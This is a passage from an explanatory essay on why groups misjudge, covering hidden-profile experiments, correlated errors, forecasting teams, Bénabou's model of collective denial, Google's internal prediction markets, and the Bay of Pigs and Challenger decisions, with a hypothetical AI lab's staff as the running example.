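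### Facts that only one person knows

A group may also fail to use what its members know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of students choose among imaginary candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, Stasser and Titus gave everyone the same few facts in favour of a weaker candidate and divided the best candidate's strengths among the members, so each member's information favoured the weaker one. Together, the members had all the information they needed, but few of these groups chose the best candidate. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile.

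The AI lab could face the same problem. Suppose all ten reviewers know three facts that favour the nine-month schedule. Five equally important facts count against it, but five reviewers each know a different one of these and the other five know none. Every reviewer knows three reasons for the schedule and at most one against it, so all ten support it. If they shared all eight facts, they would see five reasons against the schedule and three for it, and would reject it.

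The meeting is unlikely to bring out most of those facts. Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. The chance that at least one of the ten mentions a fact they all know is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but a fact known to only one of them still has a 30% chance of coming up. On average, the reviewers will hear 2.9 of the three facts in favour and only 1.5 of the five against, yet they will leave believing that they have looked at the evidence on both sides.

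The facts in this example go unmentioned because fewer people know them, not because anyone is afraid to speak or deliberately hides anything. The problem gets worse because people are more willing to repeat information that others recognize and, once they have formed a preference, may pay little attention to a new fact that conflicts with it.

Li Lu, Y. Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 25 years of hidden-profile experiments in a meta-analysis. Groups discussed shared information far more than unshared information, and they were much less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Groups that brought up more of the unshared facts tended to decide better. However, experimenters design these tasks so that the unshared facts reverse the decision, and no one knows how often that happens in real decisions. When the unshared facts support the same choice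 as the shared ones, neglecting them does not harm the decision.

### What is the agreement of twenty people worth?

When several people agree, their agreement is strong evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a leaked memo about a rival's problems should double the odds that a lab will finish first, from 1:1 to 2:1, or a 67% chance. If five colleagues mention the memo to the lab's director and he treats each mention as new evidence, he will double the odds five times and reach 32:1, or 97%.

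More often, colleagues share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose 20 people each make an estimate, and the typical size of their errors (the standard deviation) is σ. Suppose also that any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.6, because they rely on much of the same data and many of the same assumptions. Each person's error then consists of a shared part, with a variance of 0.6σ², and a personal part, with a variance of 0.4σ². Averaging divides the variance of the personal part by 20, because the personal errors partly cancel out. It leaves the shared part unchanged, so:

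standard error of the average = σ√(0.6 + 0.4/20) = σ√0.62 ≈ 0.79σ

Suppose 20 people make estimates whose errors each have standard deviation σ and a pairwise correlation of 0.6. The standard error of their average is about 0.79σ, compared with 0.22σ if their errors were independent. The group is therefore equivalent to only about 1.6 independent judges. Two equally accurate outsiders with unrelated errors would do slightly better, with a standard error of 0.71σ. Hiring more people of the same kind would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent judges.

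A group that overlooks this will be badly overprecise, even if nobody in it is vain or dishonest. If the 20 people treat their errors as independent and calculate a range that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the range will contain it only about 36% of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

Discussion can make a group's average estimate less accurate while bringing its members closer to agreement. Suppose the correlation between 20 people's errors rose from 0.2 to 0.6 when they talked, while each person's typical error stayed at σ. The standard error of their average would rise from 0.49σ to 0.79σ, but the typical spread of their estimates around that average would shrink by about 30%, so they would seem to be converging on the answer. To make up for the lost independence, discussion would have to reduce each person's typical error by about 38%. That is possible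 if members bring different facts and exchange them, but unlikely if they mainly repeat what everyone already knows.

The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, and no one has measured it inside an AI lab. It probably varies by question. It is likely to be high when staff answer from the same internal test results, and higher still if the lab mostly attracts people who already share its outlook.

### When groups neither help nor harm

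Some research has found groups about as biased as individuals. Kertzer and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on tendencies that can push a country toward conflict: to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it, to assume that an adversary caused harm on purpose, and to gamble to avoid a loss.

Groups showed these biases about as strongly as people deciding alone. Groups in which a leader had the final say did not differ significantly from those whose members decided together, and diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones. These results count against both the expectation that a committee will correct its members' errors and the claim that groups routinely make biases worse. The groups were temporary, so the experiments are weaker evidence about ministers or officials who have worked together for years.

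In *Wise teamwork* (2021), Silver, Mellers and Tetlock tried to predict when discussion helps. They compared the results of 969 face-to-face discussions of factual questions, from historical dates to stock prices, with the average of the members' earlier independent answers. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make them more accurate, but the results were mixed. Discussion was more likely to help when the more knowledgeable members had also been more confident, since groups tend to listen to their most confident members. It would therefore be less likely to help in a lab where confidence reflects enthusiasm rather than knowledge.

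### Teams that forecast better

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports two years of results on 199 questions about world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25. About two-thirds also received one of two kinds of training, which took around 45 minutes. The more effective kind taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to watch for overconfidence.

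Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Someone who gives 90% to an event that then happens scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it does not happen, the score is 1.62. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and lower scores are better. These were the average scores in the first year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

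| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone but shown others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Untrained teams were barely ahead of individuals in the first week but well ahead by the last. Seeing other people's numbers helped much less than being able to discuss the reasons for them. Team members exchanged news articles and arguments, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was weak.

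In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the best 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams of 12, whose average score in the last week was 0.07. Working in a team also improved calibration that year, so discussion did not simply raise confidence. Some overconfidence remained, since forecasters who said 100% when a question had not been open long were right only about 70% of the time.

Teams could also be more wrong than individuals when something unlikely happened. In one question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The tournament scored the answer as yes in December, after a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals 1.31, about what they would have scored with steady forecasts of 15% and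 19%. One surprise does not show that the teams' low forecasts were unreasonable.

### Why the results differ

The tournament's regular, clear feedback may well account for the forecasters' good calibration, but it cannot explain why teams beat individuals, because both received it. Feedback also does not always help. Minson and colleagues (2011) told pairs how accurate their estimates had been, but this neither made them listen more to their partners nor improved their accuracy.

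A better explanation is that the forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study had far more opportunity to learn something new from one another than the sports predictors in Heath and Gonzalez's studies did. Mellers and colleagues recruited through professional societies, universities and blogs, and their teams had about three months on an average question to find new information. Team members did not need to agree, because each submitted a separate forecast. They also received instruction in constructive criticism, which solo forecasters did not, so the teams' advantage includes the effect of that instruction.

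How people discuss an estimate also affects its accuracy. In the experiments by Minson and colleagues, pairs who had to reach a joint estimate through discussion became more accurate than pairs who only exchanged numbers. Partners gained more from asking about the basis of each other's estimates than from explaining their own. This fits Heath and Gonzalez's idea that people become surer of a view by defending it. But established dance partners gained nothing from collaborating when they estimated their own competition scores, because both were already too optimistic and neither could correct the other.

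Like the students who forecast their own puzzle times, the dance partners were also judging their own performance. The tournament forecasters predicted events they had no part in, and could lower a probability without disappointing a colleague. A lab estimating its own launch date is more like the dancers. When it forecasts a new export rule or a competitor's next release, it is more like the tournament teams, provided its staff have varied sources and no strong wish for a particular answer. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so their relative importance is uncertain.

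Discussion within groups can also be combined with independence between them. Tom Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment with a live audience in which 280 groups of five people agreed on answers after brief discussions. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 individual answers. Each group could correct some of its members' mistakes, and the groups had not influenced one another.

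By the earlier arithmetic, that separation can nearly halve the standard error of the average. If 20 people whose errors correlate at 0.6 form a single group, the standard error of their average is 0.79σ. If they form four separate groups of five, with the same correlation inside each group and none between groups, it falls to 0.41σ. Four teams from the same AI lab would gain less, because they would still share much of the same data and many of the same hopes.

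## Why do optimists gather in one organization, and why does bad news stop travelling up?

People choose where they work, whereas in most experiments the researchers decide who is in each group. Someone who thinks a lab will fail is unlikely to apply to it, so a team's members may already be too optimistic when they first meet. Once they join, their income and reputation depend on the project, which gives them reasons to disbelieve bad news or keep it to themselves. Economists have modelled both effects, mostly without assuming that anyone is vain or afraid of losing friends.

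### Optimism through selection

The economist Eric Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considered people who start from different beliefs and each choose the action they think is most likely to succeed. Even if they overestimate an action's chances as often as they underestimate them, they are more likely to choose an action they overestimate, because the error makes it more appealing.

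Suppose four AI programs are competing, exactly one will end up leading, and each has a 25% chance. People's estimates for any one program follow a normal distribution with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Only those who give a program more than 35% join it. That is about 16% of people, and their average estimate is:

25 + 10 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 40%

Here 0.242 is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation above its average, and 0.159 is the share of people beyond that point. The four teams' beliefs add up to about 161%, although the true chances add up to 100% and the population as a whole was unbiased.

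The example assumes that estimates are correct on average, that they differ for reasons unrelated to a program's real chance, that people choose a program based only on their estimates, and that they don't revise those estimates after joining. In practice, people also consider salary and location, which weakens the effect. A program that really was stronger would also attract some people because they correctly saw that it was stronger. But the result does not depend on the 35% cutoff. If each person's four estimates add up to 100% and everyone joins the program they rate highest, members still give their own program about 37% on average, and the four teams' average estimates for their own programs add up to about 148%.

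The most disputable assumption is that members do not correct for how they came to join. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes the same problem for anyone who chooses between options using imperfect estimates. If three options are equally good, the one that looks best will on average fall short of its estimate by about 85% of the estimates' standard deviation. With 30 options, the shortfall is about twice the standard deviation. The paper recommends adjusting the estimates for their uncertainty. A recruit who knew that all the disagreement was noise would go back to 25%, but people in Van den Steen's model do not, because they think those who disagree with them are mistaken.

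The same mechanism produces several other apparent signs of vanity. People credit their successes to their own choices, blame failures on outside events, expect to outperform others, and are too sure of their estimates. In a related working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen explains why every member of a group might think himself the best, and why two partners' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

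Moore and Healy found that students tended to think they had done worse than others on hard quizzes, but those students had not chosen to take them. Selection may also offset this tendency among people who choose to compete. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites experiments by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo in which people who overestimated how they compared with others were more likely to enter markets that rewarded relative performance. A race between AI programs also rewards relative performance, so its entrants may overestimate how they compare with their rivals even though the work is hard.

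Hiring can preserve an organization's shared beliefs after its founders have left. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, describes three ways people in a firm come to share beliefs: firms screen applicants, applicants choose firms they agree with, and employees learn together under a manager's direction. In his model, these beliefs can survive staff turnover, and they are stronger among more important employees and in firms that are older and more successful, let employees make important decisions, and have a manager with strong beliefs. Van den Steen warns that success may produce a strong culture, so finding strong cultures in successful firms does not show that culture caused the success.

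### How denial spreads

Selection explains why a team might start out too hopeful, but later evidence could still correct its view. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou asked why a whole group might ignore a warning that every member has seen. In his basic model, nobody has private information or punishes dissent, and each person decides alone whether to accept or ignore the warning.

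The model has four steps:

1. Everyone sees the same news about a joint project. With probability q the news is good and the project's value is θH. Otherwise the news is bad and its value is θL.
2. Each person who sees bad news either accepts it or denies it, by explaining it away, avoiding the thought of it or forgetting it.
3. Each person decides whether to keep working on the project, at a personal cost c.
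4. The project pays off. A share α of each person's result depends on his own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on the average effort of his colleagues.

Between the third and fourth steps, people feel hope or dread about the outcome, and Bénabou gives these anticipatory feelings a weight s. Denial makes the wait more pleasant, but it also leads people to keep working on a bad project. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) apply a similar trade-off to individuals. They find that a small optimistic bias typically makes people clearly happier in the present and does much less harm through worse decisions.

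Self-deception has a limit in this model because people know their own habits. Someone who always ignores bad news would think the news was good either way, so he cannot fully trust that impression and is left with the probability q he started with.

Denial spreads when colleagues' denial makes your own situation worse. If their carrying on with a project increases the losses, the truth becomes harder to face and you have more reason to avoid it. But when a disappointing project is still worth some effort, you benefit from their carrying on, which makes the bad news less bad and easier to accept. Bénabou calls this the Mutually Assured Delusion principle.

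The second case can trap a group. Bénabou shows that universal realism and universal denial can both be stable when:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side of the condition reflects the basic temptation to believe in the good outcome, and the right side is the loss that colleagues in denial impose on each person. If the condition holds, there is a range of values of s for which each person does best to do what everyone else does, whether that is accepting bad news or ignoring it.

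For the ten people at the AI lab, the bad news could be an early test result suggesting that their training method will fail. If q = 0.8, θH = 10, θL = −10, α = 0.2, c = 1 and s = 0.25, and denial itself carries almost no penalty, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right side is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. The table shows the result for one engineer after the bad news.

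| What her colleagues do | She accepts the news and stops | She ignores the news and carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stop | 0 | −1 (effort) − 2 (loss) + 2.5 (hope) = −0.5 |
| Ignore it and carry on | −8 (loss) − 2 (dread) = −10 | −1 (effort) − 10 (loss) + 1.5 (hope) = −9.5 |

If her colleagues stop, she does better by stopping too. If they carry on, she will suffer most of the loss whatever she does, and she does slightly better by not thinking about it. Habitual denial has made her unsure whether good news is real, so her hope in the second row is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 instead of 10.

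Everyone would prefer the realistic group, whose members get 0 after bad news, compared with −9.5 in the group in denial. Denial also lowers each person's payoff after good news by one unit, because nobody can fully trust the news. Averaged over good and bad news, denial lowers each person's payoff by 0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.7 units.

The trap disappears if people depend less on one another. If colleagues' efforts determined only 30% of each person's result, the right side of the condition would fall to 3, and everyone would accept the news even with the same weight on feelings. Bénabou therefore expects collective denial mainly in closed groups whose members share a fate and cannot easily leave. He treats this shared fate as a more practical definition of cohesiveness. It differs from friendship, which experimenters varied with little effect. Employees of an AI lab could share a fate in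 this sense if they hold company shares they cannot sell.

The evidence for the individual part of the model is fairly good. Bénabou cites experiments by David Eil and Justin Rao and by Markus Möbius and colleagues that found people adjusted their beliefs less after bad news about their IQ ranking than after good news. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random. Outside the laboratory, Ing-Haw Cheng and colleagues found that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts of unrelated companies to buy a home at the peak of the American housing bubble. That is hard to explain if the managers secretly expected a crash.

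The evidence that denial spreads between colleagues is much weaker. Bénabou acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries. Enron employees, for example, held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company shares, and most never sold, although they could have at nearly any point. They may have been in denial, but they may also have known too little about the fraud or never reviewed their investments.

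### Leaders and bearers of bad news

If a manager invests too much in a failing project, his workers may lose their jobs, but he loses little if they put too much effort into it. Bénabou shows that the manager's beliefs can then spread to his workers. Under certain conditions, they accept bad news if he accepts it and ignore it if he ignores it. Their attitude affects his only when both are partly in denial. The manager does not need to threaten anyone, and Bénabou suggests that a dictator could likewise rely on people's own rationalizations instead of constant censorship.

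In the experiments on directive leaders, members mostly complied outwardly, whereas the workers in Bénabou's model come to share the manager's belief. The experiments do not rule out his account, because the livelihoods of the students who took part did not depend on the leader's judgment.

Bénabou also explains why a group may reject a warning it would have been wise to invite. Suppose the lab has already spent its money when a colleague raises the test result again. Her warning can no longer prevent the loss, and it makes waiting for it more unpleasant. The others may refuse to listen or try to silence her. If everyone expects this, denial becomes more attractive from the start, because nobody is likely to challenge it later. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

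A warning is more useful if it arrives before the money is spent. With the numbers above, everyone would be better off if the whole group heard it and changed course. But they would have to change course together, and they may suspect the dissenter's motives if her interests differ from theirs. If people care enough about hope, they will all prefer not to listen even to an early warning. Yet before any news arrives, the same people would want dissenters protected, because in this model harmful denial makes them worse off on average. People can therefore easily make a sincere promise to welcome criticism at the start of a project and still be tempted to break it when the criticism comes.

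### Reports that please the boss

Employees may also fail to report bad news that they believe. In *A Theory of Yes Men* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how an ordinary bonus can encourage them to distort their reports. Suppose a manager pays an engineer to estimate how long a training run will take. He cannot observe her effort, so he compares her answer with his own rough estimate and pays her more if the two are close. This rewards effort because careful work should bring her answer closer to the truth, and his estimate should also be roughly right.

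If she has no idea what he thinks, her best strategy is to report what she found. But if her evidence points to 13 months and he has let slip that he expects nine, she does better to report something in between, perhaps 11. Her answer then mixes her evidence with his own opinion, and he may take it as partial confirmation. Even if he suspects that she shaded her answer, he cannot fully correct for it without knowing how well she had guessed his view.

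As Bénabou points out, the workers in Prendergast's model never adopt the manager's belief, and the manager wants only the truth. The distortion comes from how he judges their work. He could make the bonus smaller, but then they would have less reason to investigate. A leader therefore has a reason to keep his estimate to himself until he has heard from others, even if he is sure he welcomes disagreement.

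The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave a broader explanation in *Organizational Silence* (2000). They argued that some managers fear negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organization. Such managers tend to keep decisions at the top and provide few formal ways to send criticism upward. Employees talk to one another about what happens to people who object, and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The article is theoretical, so its explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how often each step happens.

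Colleagues can also maintain the silence. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, analyse why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs. An organization's norms can then differ from what its members think, which they find is more likely in attractive organizations. A prestigious lab could therefore have a strong norm of optimism even if many of its staff had private doubts.

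A little filtering at each level can remove most warnings. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of being in serious trouble, and its engineers always report trouble when they find it. The report must pass through four managers, each of whom has an 80% chance of passing it on. The chance that it reaches the chief executive is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If she hears nothing, the chance of trouble has fallen only from 20% to about 13%. She will be much too confident if she takes the silence to mean that all is well.

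### What Google employees bet on

Internal prediction markets let researchers observe employees' expectations without asking their managers. Google started one in April 2005. Employees used an artificial currency to trade securities that paid one unit if a particular event happened, such as a product leaving its test phase on time, and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.60 implied a chance of roughly 60%. At the end of each quarter, Google converted the currency into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analysed 270 markets in which 1,463 people traded.

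Prices of outcomes that would be good for Google were about 10 percentage points too high overall. The bias was much larger in markets with two outcomes, where trades in the better outcome were priced at 46% on average but paid off only about a fifth of the time, a gap of 26 points. In markets with five outcomes, traders mainly overpriced the middle ones. The optimism appeared only in markets on outcomes most directly under Google's control. Studies of people forecasting their own tasks show a similar pattern.

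New employees were more likely to take the optimistic side, and people with longer service and more trading experience were better calibrated. That fits the idea that people join a company partly because they overrate it and learn better later, but the comparison alone can't rule out that new employees were optimistic because they were inexperienced traders. The bias was also stronger on and just after days when Google's share price rose. This suggests that mood or personal stakes affected the forecasts, though good company news may have affected both the share price and the forecasts.

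Cowgill and colleagues also compared employees' trades with where they sat. Employees who shared an office made the most similar trades, and the similarity declined with distance along the same floor. People on different floors of one building traded no more alike than people in different cities. American employees moved offices about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether sitting close together made trades more similar or like-minded people had chosen to sit together. Google (2008) reported that trades became correlated soon after people began to sit near each other.

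The correlation between neighbours' trades does not show whether they passed on useful facts or unjustified confidence, but either way their forecasts should not count as independent opinions. Having professional contacts, sharing email lists and working in the same part of the company also made people's trades more alike. Most measures of demographic similarity did not, so a team with varied backgrounds could still hold very similar forecasts.

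A later analysis, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), found that traders who worked on a project, or had a friend who did, were more likely than others to bet on a good outcome for it. These insiders made 10% of the trades and broke even on average. Longer-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money, so knowledge of the company seems to have improved judgment.

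Some insiders may have been trying to influence management rather than stating their real beliefs. Google displayed the prices on its intranet home page, so an optimistic trade could make a project look better. But bad news could also reach management through the markets. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new team, and traders repeatedly bet that the post would stay empty. A senior executive told a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", to laughter. Management then changed its plans for the team and filled the post that quarter.

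Cowgill and Zitzewitz found optimism at Ford too, in markets on how focus groups would rate new car features. At Google, the biases had disappeared by the end of the period as experienced traders bet against them. Market prices also predicted outcomes better than the expert estimates Google had used to design the securities. These results come from volunteers at Google, where Cowgill had worked and helped create the markets. They are still good evidence that employees can share an optimistic bias, and that a company can reduce it by giving informed people a reason to contradict it.

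### When shared confidence helps

An organization may have good reason to tolerate some optimism. People who expect to succeed may work harder, accept lower pay in exchange for shares, and take risks that benefit others. Bénabou cites another of Van den Steen's models, in which a manager with a strong vision attracts employees who share it, which makes them easier to coordinate and motivate. Ten engineers who agree on a training method, even one they overrate, may achieve more in nine months than ten who keep debating which one to use.

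Bénabou calls useful collective optimism "group morale," and his model specifies when it helps. It would help the ten people at the lab, for example, if bad news meant a project value of 2 instead of −10. Each person gives up 1 unit by making an effort and gets back only 0.4, so a realist stops. But his effort also brings his colleagues 1.6 in total, so everyone would gain if they all continued. If they ignore the bad news, they do continue, and each is better off by 0.3 units on average, even after allowing for the damage to their trust in good news. When bad news meant a value of −10, the same habit left each of them 2.7 units worse off.

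The evidence on real firms is also mixed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite a study by Mitchell Hoffman in which overconfidence led truck drivers to choose more training, and one by Ian Larkin and Stephen Leider in which it led employees to choose pay that rose more steeply with performance. Both choices lowered the employers' costs. But Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate found that overconfident chief executives made mergers that were associated with worse stock performance. The difference is consistent with Bénabou's argument, because a driver's misjudgment does much less damage to colleagues than a chief executive's, which can harm the whole firm.

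Leaders can also motivate people without anyone holding a false belief. Bénabou mentions a model by Benjamin Hermalin in which a leader who knows that a project is promising works extra hard, and the others see this and work harder too. False optimism is most useful where a leader cannot motivate people in this way and the worst outcome is mild. Bénabou concludes that a "can-do" attitude may help people start an organization but become dangerous when it takes on projects with much larger possible losses.

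## Did groupthink cause the Bay of Pigs, the Challenger launch and the Iraq weapons error?

Writers on groupthink often cite three American failures: the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and the intelligence agencies' conclusion in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators questioned the people involved in each, leaving an unusually full record of what they believed and who disagreed. In all three cases, somebody had good reason for doubt beforehand. What happened to those doubts differed, and pressure to agree explains only part of it.

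### The Bay of Pigs

On 17 April 1961, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed well over a thousand Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. According to Janis, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers wrongly believed that the United States could hide its part in the operation, that old bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, and that Castro's army was too weak to overrun a small brigade.

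Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, argued against the plan in a memorandum but said very little at the meetings. He later reproached himself for this and described "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him the president had decided and everyone should now help. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, knew that three officials outside the group objected strongly but did not tell the others. The president asked more sceptical questions than anyone but let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt immediately. When he asked the advisers for their votes, he did not call on Schlesinger.

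These are recognizable cases of self-censorship and mindguarding, but Schlesinger kept his private judgment throughout. Esser reports that Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases and counted the Bay of Pigs as one in which members agreed publicly without being privately convinced. Janis had thought groupthink worked mainly by changing what people believed.

Janis also claimed that none of Kennedy's advisers questioned the CIA's planners about their assumptions. Documents released since then do not support so strong a claim. Ten weeks before the landing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, sent Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, an evaluation of the plan. They warned that the air strikes could fail if the CIA had misjudged Cuba's air defences. They had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight, and only 18 of the brigade's 826 men had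 logistics jobs. They thought the landing should succeed, but that without a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. A few days later, according to a chronology from the A-Mark Foundation, officials from the CIA, the White House and the State and Defense departments discussed the chances of an uprising. They did not question whether the plan was sound, but they could not agree on what to recommend.

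The Chiefs concluded that the plan had a "fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) traces how differently people read those words. General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, said 15 years later that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. He had meant the phrase as a warning, using "fair" as one might for a C on a test, and McNamara recalled reading it that way. The head of the Marine Corps, one of the officers advising on the plan, thought it should have worked. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefings, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

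A military review could be largely favourable and still imply odds of three in ten. Suppose the exiles had a two-in-three chance of holding their beachhead and there was a 45% chance of an uprising, the middle of the range McNamara later gave. If they needed both, their chance of overthrowing Castro was about 0.67 × 0.45, or 30%. Gray gave his figure long after the failure, when he had reason to remember his warning as clearer than it was. But the misunderstanding could have arisen without anyone suppressing a doubt, and a number in the evaluation could have prevented it even in a group that valued agreement.

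The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, which contains notes from a May 1961 inquiry, shows more confusion. The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near Trinidad, a town close to mountains where the exiles could have fought on as guerrillas. The planners then moved the landing to the swampy Zapata area, which had an airstrip that the exiles could claim their bombers were flying from. General Earle Wheeler, who directed the Chiefs' staff, told the inquiry that the Chiefs had considered the new plan for no more than 48 hours. Nobody had studied in detail whether guerrillas could operate in the swamp. McNamara believed the Chiefs preferred Zapata to Trinidad, but Wheeler remembered Zapata as the least objectionable of three alternatives to Trinidad.

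McNamara also told the inquiry that he had known success was only marginally likely, and that everyone in the room had approved the plan anyway. His reasons included that bringing the exiles home would make the United States look unwilling to help others fight Communism, and that there might never be a second chance to overthrow Castro without using American troops. His account fits *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later* (Kramer, 1998), which drew on declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs. It concluded that Kennedy had judged his options mainly by their political consequences, and that Janis had exaggerated the role of group dynamics. A president who fears the political damage from cancelling a plan may go ahead with a three-in-ten chance of success without overestimating that chance.

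The same political concerns also made the plan worse. McNamara described a "gradual erosion" as officials cut air support and changed the landing site to hide American involvement. It is harder to establish whether they recognized how far the odds had fallen. McNamara was speaking soon after a humiliating defeat and had an interest in appearing realistic. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, had argued beforehand that the exiles had a good chance of overthrowing Castro or at least starting a damaging civil war. His later reply to the agency's internal review, *Analysis by CIA Deputy Director for Plans Bissell*, lists a failure to appraise the chances realistically among the charges against him and his colleagues.

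Kramer's account explains why Kennedy wanted to go ahead and kept the operation small, but it explains less well why Schlesinger fell silent or Rusk kept objections to himself. The two accounts differ most on what would have happened if everyone had spoken freely. Janis thought the warnings Rusk withheld might have made Kennedy reconsider. If Kramer is right, Kennedy would probably have approved some version of the landing anyway. There isn't enough evidence in the documents to determine whether he would have.

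### The missile crisis as a contrast

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy turned to many of the same advisers, who considered options ranging from diplomacy to invasion before he chose a naval blockade. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. In his 1972 book, Janis argued that Kennedy had learned from the Bay of Pigs and changed how the group worked. He asked the advisers to consider the whole problem and not just their departments' concerns, gave his brother and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen the job of attacking weak arguments, and invited outside experts. He also divided the group into smaller groups and stayed away from some early meetings.

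The contrast is useful because the president and much of the group were the same, so neither a lack of ability nor friendship can easily explain the difference. But this time no agency had spent months preparing a plan it was eager to defend, and everyone knew that a mistake could lead to nuclear war. A good outcome also depended on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backing down.

The committee did not make every important choice. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, revealed in his 1988 book *Danger and Survival* that a small part of the group had agreed, without telling the other members, to offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. Secrecy and political calculation also played a part in the decision that Janis held up as a model. The crisis is good evidence that a leader can get the same people to examine more options, but weaker evidence that examining them produced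 the settlement.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets after a very cold night. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had discussed that danger with NASA the evening before the launch.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the discussion from testimony. Thiokol's engineers expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch. The coldest launch so far, in January 1985, had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had leaked past the first of two O-rings and blackened the grease behind it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint, and Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. Someone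 pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak had been much worse on the colder flight, but when asked to quantify the danger, he said he didn't have the data.

George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and left the call for about 30. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting, with a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerry Mason, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, and three other managers then reversed it.

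Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues were instead trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. This change in the burden of proof made incomplete evidence of danger a reason to launch.

People disagree about how much of this was groupthink. Esser and a colleague coded statements in the commission's report and found twice as many that fitted the theory as contradicted it. The proportion that fitted rose during the final day. But the investigators who wrote the report already knew that the decision had been disastrous. Esser describes another study of the accident that found all eight of Janis's symptoms, whereas his own later account found only five. Since researchers disagreed about three of the eight symptoms in such a well-documented case, the symptoms are a poor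 basis for diagnosing an organization from outside.

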